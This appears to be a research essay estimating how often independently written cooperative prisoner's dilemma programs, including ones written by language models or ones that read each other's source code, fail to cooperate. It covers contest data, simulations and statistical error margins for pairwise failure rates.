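1. Ten matches of 20 rounds contain 400 moves, so the programs made 342 cooperative moves.
2. Each round of mutual cooperation before round 20 leads to two moves in the next round, one by each program. The 306 moves therefore followed 153 rounds of mutual cooperation.
3. Eight matches could supply at most 8 × 19 = 152 of those rounds, so at least nine of the ten pairs cooperated at some point.
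4. Only one of the 306 moves was a defection, so mutual cooperation broke down only once. At least eight pairs were therefore still cooperating in round 20.
5. Adding the eight to ten pairs that cooperated in round 20 gives 161 to 163 rounds of mutual cooperation out of 200, or about 81%.

The programs failed to cooperate in about 19% of rounds. Roughly half of these failures were mutual defections (19 to 21 rounds), and the rest were one-sided (16 to 20 rounds). At most one was a last-round defection after mutual cooperation, which was common in the 2014 contest.

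The totals don't show how the failures were spread across the pairs. Eight pairs may have cooperated throughout, while a ninth stopped cooperating after the first round and the tenth never cooperated. Or all ten may have ended up cooperating after failing to do so in three or four rounds each, mostly at the start. Anyone interested in the one-shot game would want the first-round results alone, but the totals are consistent with anywhere from none to nine of the ten pairs cooperating in that round.

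The prompt also gave the same advice for both programs, much as So8res's tutorial did for the 2013 entrants. It suggested cooperating in the first round and falling back on tit for tat if the analysis of the opponent's code was inconclusive. Two programs that follow this advice will cooperate even if both analyses are inconclusive, so the 81% may be due more to the advice than to code reading.

Other suggestions could have caused failures. One was to be cautious if the opponent's code was long and complex, but a program that follows the suggestions would itself be long and complex. Another was to count how often the words "COOPERATE" and "DEFECT" appeared in the opponent's code. Every conditional cooperator needs some instruction to defect, so a crude word count could penalise the programs it should accept.

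### Four models asked for cooperative programs

A larger set of model-written programs shows how much the wording of the request matters. For *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four models each write 25 cooperative strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma under each of three prompts and turn them into Python. The programs saw only past moves, not source code, and each match lasted 1,000 rounds. The default prompt described the game directly. The "prose" prompt disguised the game as a real situation, such as a trade negotiation, and the model then translated its strategy back into the game. The "refine" prompt had the model criticise and rewrite its own default strategy.

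The table shows the average payoff per round when one cooperative program by a model met another by the same model under the same prompt. A payoff of 3 means that both programs cooperated in every round.

| Model | Default | Prose | Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.982 | 3.000 | 2.997 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.000 | 2.574 | 2.998 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.998 | 2.979 | 2.685 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 3.000 | 2.914 | 2.846 |

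Under the default prompt, cooperative programs cooperated with one another in 99.1% to 100% of their moves. Claude's programs had the lowest rate. Their average payoff of 2.982 is what we would expect if almost all their failures were mutual defections, in about 0.9% of rounds.

Changing the prompt made a large difference to some models' scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash's programs averaged 2.574 points under the prose prompt, compared with 3 for full cooperation. Mutual defection lowers a pair's average by 2 points and one-sided defection lowers it by less, so these programs failed to cooperate in at least 21% of rounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro's failed in at least 16% of rounds after refinement, and GPT-5.4 Mini's in at least 8%. The prompts all asked for a cooperative strategy. The study doesn't explain the drops, but some programs must have defected first, because otherwise all of them would have scored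 exactly 3.

These rates probably understate how often programs written by strangers fail to cooperate. Every match was between programs from the same model and the same prompt, while strangers would differ in both. Zúñiga Bolívar also kept replacing programs that didn't run, until each group had 25 working ones, so the rates exclude failures like nshepperd's crash. He lists populations that mix models from different companies as an open question.

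### Agents built on different models

No published experiment appears to measure how often cooperative designs by different language models fail to cooperate with each other, either for programs that read each other's code or for agents that read each other's prompts. Some 2026 studies come close to measuring this.

*CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, pairs different models in every possible combination. The models choose moves directly instead of writing programs, and they are told to maximise their own points. In the unmodified social dilemmas, all the modern models defected throughout. The benchmark then adds mechanisms that make cooperation rational for a self-interested player, and the amount of cooperation among mixed models varied greatly from one mechanism to another. But defecting because of selfish instructions isn't a failure in the sense that matters here,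 since nobody asked the models to cooperate.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) applies the same framework to nine models in one-shot dilemmas. Its prompt tells each model that the other agent's decision-making is some percentage "similar to yours" and that the other agent has the same information. The study finds that this can induce cooperation. The experimenter states how similar the agents are, whereas a source-reading program has to work this out from the code, which is the step where Ana's and Ben's programs went wrong.

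The newest study of source-reading programs uses designs by people. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, worked out the result of every pairing of eight programs for the one-shot game. Language models from Anthropic wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of proof code, which the proof checker Lean then verified.

One of the results settles Critch and colleagues' conjecture about a FairBot with a limit on proof length and its mirror image, at least in the proof system that Duclaux and colleagues use. The argument is short:

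1. The proof system treats the two moves symmetrically, so swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length.
2. If both programs have the same limit, each one's search therefore succeeds exactly when the other's does, and they always play opposite moves.
3. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.
4. FairBot must therefore defect while its mirror image cooperates.

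This holds for any limit on proof length, so letting both programs search longer would not help. The mirror-image program gets 0 every time.

A failure rate can also be calculated for the eight programs. The study doesn't record what each program's author wanted, so the calculation uses the two behavioural tests described earlier. Three conditional programs cooperate with their own copies. Of the three pairs they form, one cooperates and two have one-sided outcomes. Four conditional programs cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. Of the six pairs they form, two cooperate, two have one-sided outcomes and two defect on each other. The failure rate is 67% under either test, although one of the one-sided outcomes in the first group depends on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. Duclaux and colleagues chose the programs to study which strategies survive in equilibrium, and some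 of the eight exploit unconditional cooperators, so the 67% can't be used to estimate how often programs would fail to cooperate if their independent authors wanted cooperation.

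## Simulating randomly varied cooperative designs

Researchers picked Duclaux and colleagues' eight programs and Glass's nine texts by hand, so counting pairs among them can't show how often strangers' programs would fail. A simulation can produce as many pairs as we like:

1. Define a family of cooperative programs by listing the features that can vary, such as the test a program applies to its opponent or the move it makes when the test settles nothing.
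2. Give every combination of features a probability.
3. Draw two programs independently and work out what they do against each other.
4. Repeat this many times and record the share of pairs that don't reach mutual cooperation.

If the family is small, an exact sum can replace the random draws. Let p_i be the probability that an author writes design i, and m_ij the probability that designs i and j both cooperate when they meet. Then

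failure rate = 1 − Σ_i Σ_j p_i p_j m_ij

We can find each m by running the two programs or proving what they do, but the p's describe what people write, so we can't derive them mathematically. The two models below show how much the answer depends on the p's. Both are illustrations with made-up numbers, not published results.

### Model A: groups that cooperate only with their own members

Suppose each program belongs to exactly one group, cooperates with members of that group and defects on everyone else. Text-comparing programs behave this way, with a separate group for every distinct text. If the groups have shares p_1, p_2 and so on, two randomly drawn programs belong to the same group with probability p_1² + p_2² + … and otherwise both defect, so the failure rate is 1 minus that sum.

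| Shares of the groups | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Five groups of 20% | 80% |
| Two groups of 50% | 50% |
| 80%, 10% and 10% | 34% |
| 95% and 5% | 9.5% |

The number of groups sets only an upper limit on the failure rate. With five groups, the rate can't exceed 80%, but it can be close to zero if nearly everyone belongs to the same group. Three unequal groups can have a lower failure rate than two equal ones, as the table shows. For the rate to fall below 10%, about 95% of authors have to be in one group.

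A group's size can depend on who has heard of it. In the comments on *Prisoner's Dilemma Tournament Results*, a participant whose program tried to recognise itself invited future players to put the word "LightninRoy" in their code. Anyone could join this way, but only people who had read the comment would know to do so.

Some designs cooperate across groups, as Mirror does in Glass's results. Suppose half of all authors write a design that accepts every group and that every group accepts, and the other half split evenly into five groups as before. A pair fails only if both programs come from the second half and belong to different groups, which happens in 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 20% of pairs. The acceptance has to be mutual, so adding FairBots wouldn't help Ana, whose text-comparing program rejects them.

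Designs may also differ by degree. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues study a game in which each program chooses its move using only a number, possibly noisy, that measures how different the two programs are. To get a failure rate from this, suppose designs are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1 and each program cooperates with any design within a distance d. Two random designs are more than d apart with probability (1 − d)², so the failure rate is 64% if d is 0.2 and 25% if d is 0.5. If half the programs use 0.2 and half use 0.5, the rate is 54%. This includes the roughly 20% of all pairs in which a program using 0.5 cooperates and one using 0.2 defects.

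The result also depends on how we measure difference. Duclaux and colleagues use two measures. One counts the opponents against which two programs make different moves. The other counts the edits needed to turn one program's syntax tree (a diagram of the code's structure) into the other's, relative to the size of the larger tree. If the trees left out variable names, this second measure would give a distance of zero between Ana's and Ben's programs, even though the two defect on each other.

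### Model B: mimic programs with different ranks and fallback moves

Mimic programs that count down need a move for rank 0, here called the fallback. So8res's version always cooperates at rank 0, but a warier author might choose to defect. Every program in Model B is a mimic with a rank and a fallback. The question is what happens when X, with rank r and fallback x, meets Y, with rank s and fallback y.

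1. A program of rank 0 plays its fallback.
2. If X's rank is at least 1, X simulates Y playing against a copy of X with rank r − 1, and copies Y's move.
3. If Y's rank is also at least 1, the simulated Y runs its own simulation, in which X has rank r − 1 and Y has rank s − 1, and copies X's move. X therefore makes the same move at ranks r and s as it would at ranks r − 1 and s − 1.
4. Repeating step 3 lowers both ranks together until one of them reaches 0. If X gets there first, or both get there at once, X plays x. If Y gets there first, Y plays y and X copies it.
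5. The same argument applies to Y, with the letters swapped.

If the ranks differ, the lower-ranked program's fallback decides both moves. If they are equal, each program plays its own fallback. For example, a cooperative mimic of rank 2 and a wary mimic of rank 3 both cooperate, but if the wary mimic has rank 1 instead, both defect.

Now suppose there are five equally likely ranks, and that 30% of authors choose defection as the fallback, whatever their rank.

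- The ranks differ in 80% of pairs. Both programs then cooperate with probability 70% and both defect with probability 30%.
- The ranks are equal in the other 20%. Both programs then cooperate with probability 49%, both defect with probability 9%, and only one cooperates with probability 42%.

Mutual defection therefore happens in 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.09 = 25.8% of pairs. One program cooperates while the other defects in 0.2 × 0.42 = 8.4%, and both cooperate in the remaining 65.8%. If every author chooses cooperation as the fallback, the failure rate is zero whatever the ranks are.

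The table changes the other assumptions while keeping the share of wary authors at 30%.

| Assumption | Both cooperate | One-sided | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five equally likely ranks | 65.8% | 8.4% | 25.8% |
| Everyone chooses the same rank | 49% | 42% | 9% |
| Wary authors always choose higher ranks than the others | 91% | 0% | 9% |
| Wary authors always choose lower ranks than the others | 49% | 0% | 51% |
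| Mimics stop at random, 5% of the time, instead of counting down | 59.5% | 21% | 19.5% |

The failure rate ranges from 9% to 51%, although the proportion of wary authors never changes. The third and fourth rows differ only in which authors choose which ranks. A survey that tallied ranks and fallbacks separately could produce the same tallies for both rows, so a simulation needs data on how often each rank and fallback occur together.

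Ranks matter more when the field includes other designs. One commenter on the 2013 contest had planned a program that would estimate the chance that it could affect its opponent's move, and cooperate if that chance was at least half. By the commenter's account, it would have cooperated with So8res's mimics only if their rank was 2 or more. Against mimics with ranks spread evenly from 0 to 4, cooperation would have failed 40% of the time, even if all of them had a cooperative fallback. With ranks of 3 or more, as So8res recommended, it would never have failed.

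Cooper and colleagues analyse a related model in which each player draws a random whole number and sees what the others would do if they had drawn any smaller number, much as a mimic acts on what would happen at lower ranks. They study which outcomes can be equilibria, not how often pairs of programs fail.

### Which failures an author could catch

Authors could find the problem by themselves in Model B but not in Model A. A mimic that falls back on defection also defects against its own copy, at every rank, so one test game would reveal the fault. If every author ran that test and corrected the fallback, the failure rate in Model B would drop from 34% to zero. In Model A, every program cooperates with its own copy, so the same test would reveal no fault and the failure rate would not change.

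This also makes Model B's result depend on how the pool is chosen. Including only programs that cooperate with themselves would exclude all the wary mimics and leave no failures, whereas choosing programs by their authors' stated aims would keep the wary mimics in. The 34% applies only if 30% of authors who want cooperation would submit such a program without playing it against itself, or even after seeing it fail to cooperate with itself.

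Real mimics fail in ways that Model B leaves out. In 2013, neither selbram's self-copy test nor the bug in nshepperd's program involved rank or fallback. A model with only those two features would have predicted that both programs and So8res's mimics would cooperate with each other, provided they fell back on cooperation. A simulation can contain only the variation its author thought of, and many of the 2013 failures came from details that the programs' authors had overlooked.

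### A simulated contest compared with the real one

No published study appears to draw cooperative designs at random and count how many pairs fail to cooperate. The closest informal attempt came from one of the three people who entered an unconditional cooperator in the 2013 contest. In the comments on *Prisoner's Dilemma Tournament Results*, the entrant described a Python simulation written before the deadline. It included many of the strategies described in the discussion thread, except those that relied on an unspecified function for predicting the opponent perfectly.

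An unconditional cooperator ranked fairly high in these test contests, because many of the strategies checked whether their opponent would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. It lost points mainly to random programs and unconditional defectors. The person who entered it did so partly because they expected cleverer programs to be less likely to exploit it, since those programs would still try to fool the simple ones.

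The forecast was wrong, and all three unconditional cooperators finished in the bottom six of the re-run. The simulated programs may have behaved as the entrant expected, but the real field contained different programs, including several that exploited unconditional cooperators. A public thread is also a biased sample of designs, because people who design exploitative programs may not discuss them there. A reader raised this point when another entrant said they had chosen a strategy by reading the comments.

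The entrant reported only how well the unconditional cooperator ranked, so we can't get a failure rate for conditional cooperators from the simulation. It's still useful evidence because it lets us compare an assumed set of designs with the programs people later submitted, which is rarely possible. The strategies it left out also matter, because a design that requires perfect prediction is easy to describe in a comment but hard to write. Its author might submit something much cruder or, like several people in 2013, nothing.

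### Random mixes of fixed strategies

Two recent studies start from random populations, but what they vary is how common each strategy is. The strategies themselves stay the same.

Glass drew 2,000 random starting mixes of his nine texts. He doesn't report their failure rates, but these can be calculated from the judge's decisions. If every author chose Mirror, no pair would fail. If the authors split equally among Coalition, Chivalry and Intelligence, which all fail with one another, the failure rate would be 67%. A standard result in graph theory implies that no mix of the seven conditional strategies has a higher rate. Averaged over all possible mixes of the seven, with each mix equally likely, the rate is 21%. These figures allow for two authors choosing the same strategy, which the earlier count of 29% did not.

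With the same seven texts and the same judge, the failure rate can therefore be anywhere from 0% to 67%, depending on how many people write each text.

In Glass's model, the starting shares of Coalition and Chivalry predicted which of their groups would take over for 91% of the starting mixes. Chivalry's group won only if Chivalry's share started above roughly 10% plus 1.3 times Coalition's share. When all nine strategies are equally common, Coalition earns slightly more than Chivalry (6.56 against 6.41). The model favours high earners so strongly that this small lead makes Coalition about 20 times as common as Chivalry after one step.

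Pairs within either group almost never fail, but pairs from different groups can fail often. This would matter if two communities that never had contact each settled on a different group's final mix. The first community would be one-third Coalition, which fails with 69% of the second community, one-third CC, which fails with 36%, and one-third Mirror, which fails with almost none. The failure rate between the communities would therefore be (69% + 36%) / 3, or 35%. Neither community could predict this by measuring the failure rate among its own programs.

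Duclaux and colleagues ran a similar experiment with their eight programs and payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. They drew 1,000 random starting populations and let each program's share grow whenever it earned more than average. Every population reached full cooperation. In 955 of them, three programs survived: the unconditional cooperator, the FairBot with a limit on proof length, and a program that simulates its opponent against an unconditional cooperator and copies the result.

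Full cooperation at the end is weak evidence about the programs people would write at the start. By the same averaging method as before, two programs drawn from a random starting population both cooperate only a third of the time. This figure counts the two pairs that depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs as failures, as the study's main analysis does. The remaining two-thirds is not a failure rate for cooperative authors, because the library also includes an unconditional defector and several exploiters. Cooperation rose from a third to 100% because programs that earned less became less common, and strangers who each write one program for one game cannot adjust this way.

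The outcome also depended on which programs were in the library. Duclaux and colleagues added two "troll" programs, each of which cooperates with everything except one named program, which it recognises by its exact code. With these included, 97.5% of starting populations reached full cooperation, and 23 of the 1,000 were still defecting when the simulation ended. One of the trolls targets the limited FairBot and cooperates with unconditional defectors, so it raises the defectors' payoffs and lowers those of the program that would otherwise replace them. Adding two more proof-searching programs brought the figure back to 100%.

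In another experiment, Duclaux and colleagues did vary a design setting, the caution parameter α. They gave each program probabilities for which of the eight programs its opponent might be. The program cooperated if the programs it would cooperate with had a combined probability of at least α. With α at 0.8 and signals based on behaviour, full cooperation first became possible when the signal removed 48% of the uncertainty about the opponent. With α at 1, full cooperation required complete information.

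All the programs in a given run had the same α, so the experiment shows how caution affects a population of equally cautious programs. Independent authors would choose different values, and a cautious program might then defect against a less cautious one that cooperates. Drawing a separate α for each program would show how often that happens.

### Where the distribution could come from

A simulation can't avoid guesswork by assigning equal probability to every possible program, because there are infinitely many programs and they can't all have the same positive probability. Limiting the programs' length makes the calculation possible, but nearly all the resulting texts would be nonsense that nobody would write. Assigning equal probability to every design in a short list still relies on the guesses of whoever compiles the list. If they split FairBot into two versions with different proof limits,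 FairBots become twice as common relative to each other design.

Glass declines to define a distribution over all possible strategies and treats his conclusions as valid only for the pool he used. His reason is that no strategy is best against everything, because somebody could always write another that recognises it exactly and treats it differently. Similarly, no cooperative design is compatible with every program, because somebody can always write one that defects on that design in particular, as the troll programs do. This matters in practice only if somebody would want to write such a program.

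Duclaux and colleagues weight their eight programs equally when they measure how much a signal reveals. They note that equal weights may be inappropriate when some programs are known to be more common, and that the measure also works with the real frequencies.

A useful simulation would therefore begin with designs from real authors, collected before those authors had seen one another's work. Each author would be asked for a cooperative program and would write down what it was meant to do. The simulation would then need to keep three kinds of information that the models above leave out or assume:

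- how often each design appears, including near-duplicates, because common designs have the greatest effect on the rate
- which features appear together in the same program, because the 9% and 51% in Model B come from the same share of wary authors
- the code as submitted, because a cleaned-up version of nshepperd's program would not crash.

With enough real programs, the simplest approach is to pair them directly, without inventing a family of designs. A model of the designs is useful for estimating what would happen in a different field, such as one with more beginners or without a particular tutorial, because we can change the model's probabilities to match.

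A researcher could test such a model before relying on it by building the family of designs from programs by half of the authors, using it to predict the failure rate among the other half's programs, and then running those programs against each other. The 2013 entrant's simulation would have failed this kind of test, since it predicted a good result for a program that finished near the bottom.

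## Putting an error margin on a failure rate

A failure rate measured on a few programs depends on who happened to write them. In the 2014 contest, one bot that its author had meant to withdraw could have raised the rate from 5% to 26%. A margin of error estimates how much the rate might have differed if other authors from the same population had entered instead.

When every program in a contest plays every other one, n programs form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 40 programs form 780. The textbook formula for the error margin on a percentage treats these pairs as independent observations, like respondents in a poll. But each program appears in 39 pairs, and its quirks can affect all of them. In 2013, for example, Selbram's program defected on all 20 of its opponents, so one author's mistake produced 20 failed pairs.

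Researchers who study pairs of countries have the same problem, since a revolution in one country affects its relations with all the others. *Dyadic Clustering in International Relations* (Carlson, Incerti and Aronow, 2021) reanalysed the articles using such data that appeared in *International Organization* between January 2014 and January 2020. The published standard errors, which measure how far an estimate typically falls from the true value, were on average about half as large as those that allowed for pairs with a country in common. Even so, 67% of the statistically significant findings stayed significant after the correction. *Dyadic Regression* (2019) warns more generally that ignoring shared members usually makes standard errors too small and produces too many false positives.

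### The variance of a rate over pairs

Hoeffding (1948), in *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution*, studied averages taken over all the pairs, or all the larger groups, in a sample and called them U-statistics. A failure rate is one of these: score each pair 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't, then take the average. Its variance, as given in a set of lecture notes by Ferguson (2005), *U-Statistics*, is

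variance = 2/(n(n − 1)) × [2(n − 2)z₁ + z₂]

and the standard error is the square root of that. The terms mean the following:

- **2/(n(n − 1))** is 1 divided by the number of pairs.
- **z₂** is the variance of a single pair's result. If f is the true failure rate, z₂ = f(1 − f). (If each pair's result is a share of many games instead of a yes or no, z₂ is the variance of those shares, which is smaller.)
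- **z₁** measures how unequal the designs are. Every design has its own expected failure rate, the share of the whole population it would fail with, and z₁ is the variance of those rates across designs.
- **2(n − 2)** is the number of other pairs that share a program with any given pair. Each of its two programs also plays n − 2 others.

Ferguson proves that the results of two pairs that share a program have covariance z₁ (covariance measures how much two results rise and fall together). If people wrote the programs independently, pairs that share no program have zero covariance. With seven programs, each pair shares a program with ten other pairs and none with the other ten, so the variance of the failure rate is (10z₁ + z₂)/21. The textbook formula would give z₂/21.

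Two populations with the same failure rate, 19%, can have very different standard errors because of z₁. In one, a tenth of the programs fail against everything, as selbram's did, and the rest all cooperate with each other. In the other, every design fails with 19% of the population. A contest with 20 programs has a standard error of 12 percentage points in the first population and 3 in the second, where z₁ is zero. The five equal groups in Model A also had a z₁ of zero, because every design there fails with 80% of the others.

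z₁ can't be more than half of z₂, according to lecture notes by Rinaldo and Mesner (2016), *Lecture 25*. It follows that n programs are worth at least n/2 independent pairs, and at most the full n(n − 1)/2. When n is large and z₁ isn't zero, the variance is close to 4z₁/n. Doubling the number of programs then roughly quadruples the number of pairs but cuts the standard error by only about 30%.

### Leaving out one strategy at a time

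Nobody knows z₁ in advance, but the results contain information about it. The jackknife uses that information by recalculating the rate with each program left out in turn. *Semi-Supervised U-statistics* (2024) traces the jackknife's use for U-statistics to a 1969 paper by Arvesen.

Glass's seven conditional strategies are a convenient example because he published every decision. Six of their 21 pairs failed to share both ways, a rate of 29%. Removing one strategy leaves 15 pairs.

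| Strategy left out | Failures among the other 15 pairs | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | 6 | 40% |
| CC | 5 | 33% |
| Anti-exploiter | 5 | 33% |
| Universalizability | 5 | 33% |
| Intelligence | 4 | 27% |
| Chivalry | 3 | 20% |
| Coalition | 2 | 13% |

The standard error comes from how much these seven rates vary:

1. Their average is 29%, the same as the original rate.
2. Subtract the average from each rate, square the differences and add them up. The total is 0.0508.
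3. Multiply by (n − 1)/n, which is 6/7 here, to get 0.0435.
4. The square root is 0.21, or 21 percentage points.

Step 3 multiplies by nearly 1, whereas the usual standard error of an average divides by 42. The larger multiplier is needed because the seven rates come from nearly the same set of strategies, so they differ much less than rates from seven new sets would.

If the 21 pairs were independent, the standard error would be 10 percentage points. The jackknife figure is about twice that, close to the factor that Carlson and colleagues found in their journal articles, so the 21 pairs give about as much information as five independent ones. A range of two standard errors either side of 29% runs from below zero to about 70%, so the seven strategies hardly narrow down the rate. The usual rule of two standard errors is also unreliable with so few strategies.

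Efron and Stein (1981), in *The Jackknife Estimate of Variance*, showed that the method tends to overstate the variance, which makes it worth checking against something else. *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* (2023) describes an unbiased estimate that it credits to Shirahata and Sakamoto. For a failure rate it's easy to calculate:

1. Square the measured rate: 0.286² = 0.0816.
2. List every way of choosing two pairs with no strategy in common. There are 105.
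3. Find the share in which both pairs failed. Here it is 5 of the 105, or 0.0476. (One of the five is Coalition with Anti-exploiter alongside Chivalry with CC.)
4. Subtract: 0.0816 − 0.0476 = 0.0340. The square root is 0.18.

The unbiased standard error is therefore 18 points, compared with 21 for the jackknife. The jackknife is higher because, with seven strategies, it counts the variance specific to particular pairs 2.4 times. This makes it mildly cautious, which is a smaller drawback than the unbiased variance estimate's, which can be negative in an unlucky sample. By the unbiased method, z₁ is about 0.05 and z₂ about 0.24, and two-thirds of the variance comes from pairs sharing a strategy.

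The rate of mutual taking is even less certain. One of the 21 pairings, Coalition against Chivalry, ended that way. Leaving out either program lowers the rate from 5% to zero, and leaving out any of the other five raises it to 7%. The jackknife standard error is 7 points, larger than the rate.

The choice of strategies adds much more uncertainty than the choice of judge. With either of the other two judges, the overall failure rate would have stayed between 14% and 33%.

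### When no pair fails

Suppose seven programs all cooperate with one another. The jackknife then gives a standard error of zero, because the failure rate is 0% whichever program is left out. The textbook formula also gives zero, so neither method shows how high the true rate might be.

A better approach is to find the 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate f that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no failures. If the 21 pairs were independent, the chance of no failures would be (1 − f)²¹, which drops to 5% when f is 13%. But the pairs share programs, and seven programs can form only three pairs with no program in common. Those three pairs are independent if the programs were written independently, and (1 − f)³ drops to 5% when f is 63%.

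The second figure is reasonable even for a contest with a perfect record. Suppose 29% of authors write programs that fail against everything and the other 71% write programs that are all compatible with each other. The failure rate is then about 50%, but there is still about a 9% chance (0.71⁷) that all seven entrants come from the compatible 71%, so a perfect record wouldn't be very surprising. If the 21 pairs were independent, a 50% failure rate would produce a perfect record only about once in two million contests.

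Counting only three pairs leaves out one of the seven programs. The Kruskal–Katona theorem in graph theory implies that the chance that n programs all cooperate with each other is at most (1 − f) to the power n/2, whatever the mix of designs. Seven programs therefore count as three and a half pairs, which lowers the upper bound from 63% to 58%. The bound can't go lower without an assumption about the designs, because a population like the one above reaches the limit exactly.

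| Programs, with no failures | Upper bound if all pairs were independent | Upper bound for any mix of designs |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 13% | 58% |
| 20 | 1.6% | 26% |
| 57 | 0.2% | 10% |
| 117 | 0.04% | 5% |

The four conditional strategies in Glass's pool that share with an unconditional cooperator had no failures in six pairs, but the upper bound on their failure rate is 78%.

### How many programs would separate 5% from 30%

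A 5% failure rate would make source-reading programs fairly dependable, and a 30% rate would make them a gamble. The number of programs needed to tell which is closer to the truth depends on some assumptions:

- The authors are independent draws from the population we care about.
- The true rate is either 5% or 30%.
- Every pair clearly either fails or succeeds.
- We accept at most a 5% chance of each mistake, taking a 5% rate for 30% or a 30% rate for 5%.

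The simplest safe design uses each program once, so its 24 pairs require 48 separately written programs. If four or more pairs fail, we conclude that the failure rate is 30% rather than 5%. That many pairs fail 3% of the time when the true rate is 5%, and three or fewer fail 4% of the time when the true rate is 30%. A smaller design with 14 pairs (28 programs) and a cutoff of three failures also has a 3% chance of mistaking a 5% rate for 30%, but it would miss a 30% rate about one time in six.

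Playing every program against every other one takes almost no extra work and may reduce the number of programs needed. The size of the reduction depends on the ratio of z₁ to z₂. The table uses the variance formula to give the number of programs whose full set of pairs would be as informative as 24 independent pairs.

| z₁ as a share of z₂ | Programs needed |
|---|---|
| 0 (all designs fail equally often) | 8 |
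| 0.1 | 13 |
| 0.2 (the estimate from Glass's strategies) | 21 |
| 0.5 (the maximum) | 48 |

Treating pairs as independent gives a requirement of eight programs. A contest organizer would do better to aim for 48, since the ratio isn't known beforehand and programming errors tend to produce the worst case, in which a few designs cause nearly all the failures. The existing pools are much smaller, with 13 programs from the 2013 contest, eight from 2014 and seven from Glass. Distinguishing 5% from 10% could take nearly 600 programs.

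Researchers who train agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners have begun to use each agent only once when they calculate margins of error. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) trained 176 agents to play a cooperative game called Yokai, using 22 implementations of one training method with eight training runs each. To calculate their margins, they used each run in only one pairing per implementation, because scoring every run against all the others breaks the independence assumption. In one implementation, three of the eight runs produced noticeably weak agents, and at least one of those three would have appeared in 18 of the 28 pairings under all-against-all scoring.

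In Oesterheld's two-group contest, every program in group A plays every program in group B. The results form a table with A's programs as rows and B's as columns, so the contest needs its own version of the calculation. Le Minh (2026), in *Uniform inference for U-statistics of exchangeable arrays under degeneracy*, shows that the jackknife overcounts variance in tables like this too, and gives a correction. For cases where the usual bell-curve approximation fails, Le Minh proposes a cautious test built from blocks that share no row or column. For a plain failure rate, this test uses each program once. With 20 programs in each group, 20 of the 400 pairs can be independent.

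### What a larger sample can't fix

All of these formulas assume that the programs are random draws from the population we want to know about. In the contests, people chose whether to enter, and those with little programming experience may have stayed out.

Suppose half the people who would use such programs are beginners. Programs by two careful authors fail to cooperate with each other 10% of the time, and any pair that includes a beginner's program fails 50% of the time. The failure rate for the whole population is then 40%. If a contest draws only one beginner for every ten careful authors, its failure rate will be about 17%. More entrants in the same proportion would shrink the standard error, but the estimate would stay near 17%.

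An analyst can do similar damage by deciding which programs count after seeing which ones failed. Excluding Coalition as an exploiter lowers the failure rate among Glass's strategies from 29% to 13%. Excluding Chivalry as well, because it punishes strategies that share with it, leaves ten pairs and no failures. An analyst who found Mirror too trivial to count could instead report 40%. There is an argument for each decision, and a reader couldn't tell from the standard error calculated afterwards that the analyst had made any of them.

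This is a weakness of the 2013 data, because entrants gave many of their explanations only after seeing the scores. The remedy is to write the inclusion rule before running any games, or to have someone who hasn't seen the results sort the programs.

An exclusion rule can change what the failure rate measures even if it is set in advance. Wolski and colleagues discarded 11 of their 22 implementations because the agents scored too low when paired with partners from their own training run. That filter suited their purpose, which was to measure how well competent agents coordinate. Among the remaining 11, agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same implementation and 4.85 with partners from a different one, so differences in code hardly affected the scores. Someone estimating how often independently written programs fail to cooperate would also want to know whether the people who wrote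 the other 11 would have submitted them anyway.

The last problem is that a contest samples only one community. Public discussion shaped several of the 2013 programs, so the results of two games with no program in common may still be related. Carlson and colleagues point out that their correction accounts for pairs that share a member but misses this kind of dependence. For example, two countries may form an alliance in response to an alliance between two of their rivals. Where that happens, even the corrected standard errors are too small.

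The ten pairs of programs that DeepSeek-V3 wrote for Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner have the same limitation. No program appears in more than one pair, so the formula for independent pairs applies. But all 20 programs came from one model and one prompt, so the margin of error covers only that model and prompt.

If failure rates differ between communities, a single contest can't show by how much. Suppose the true rates average 20%, with a standard deviation of 15 points across communities. With the worst-case formula, a contest of 100 programs from one community estimates that average with a standard error of 16 points. Most of this error comes from the choice of community, and adding programs can't bring it below 15 points. Five contests of 20 programs each, in separate communities, need the same number of authors and together estimate the average with a standard error of 9 points.

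## Judging whether a measured rate applies to realistic agents

A measured rate's margin of error does not account for differences between the people who entered the contests and the people or companies who might deploy agents that read each other's code. To apply the rate to those agents, we have to consider each difference separately and ask whether it would raise or lower the rate.

### Programming skill

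Some of the 2013 failures came from bugs, and others came from code that worked as its author intended. The last column of the table is a judgement about whether a current coding agent (a language model that writes, runs and corrects code) would repeat these failures.

| What went wrong in 2013 | Cause | Would a coding agent repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| nshepperd's program crashed when it simulated certain opponents | Bug | Unlikely if it could run the contest's software, quite possible if it had to guess how that software worked |
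| HonoreDB's program ran out of time against a program that stalled | Missing safeguard | Unlikely |
| selbram's program rejected every mimic with a countdown | Untested assumption | Unlikely if it played one test game against such a mimic |
| caa's program copied the opponent's move against a defector | Design | Possible, because the code ran as written |
| BloodyShrimp's program trapped mimics | Deliberate exploitation | Yes, if its user asked for that |

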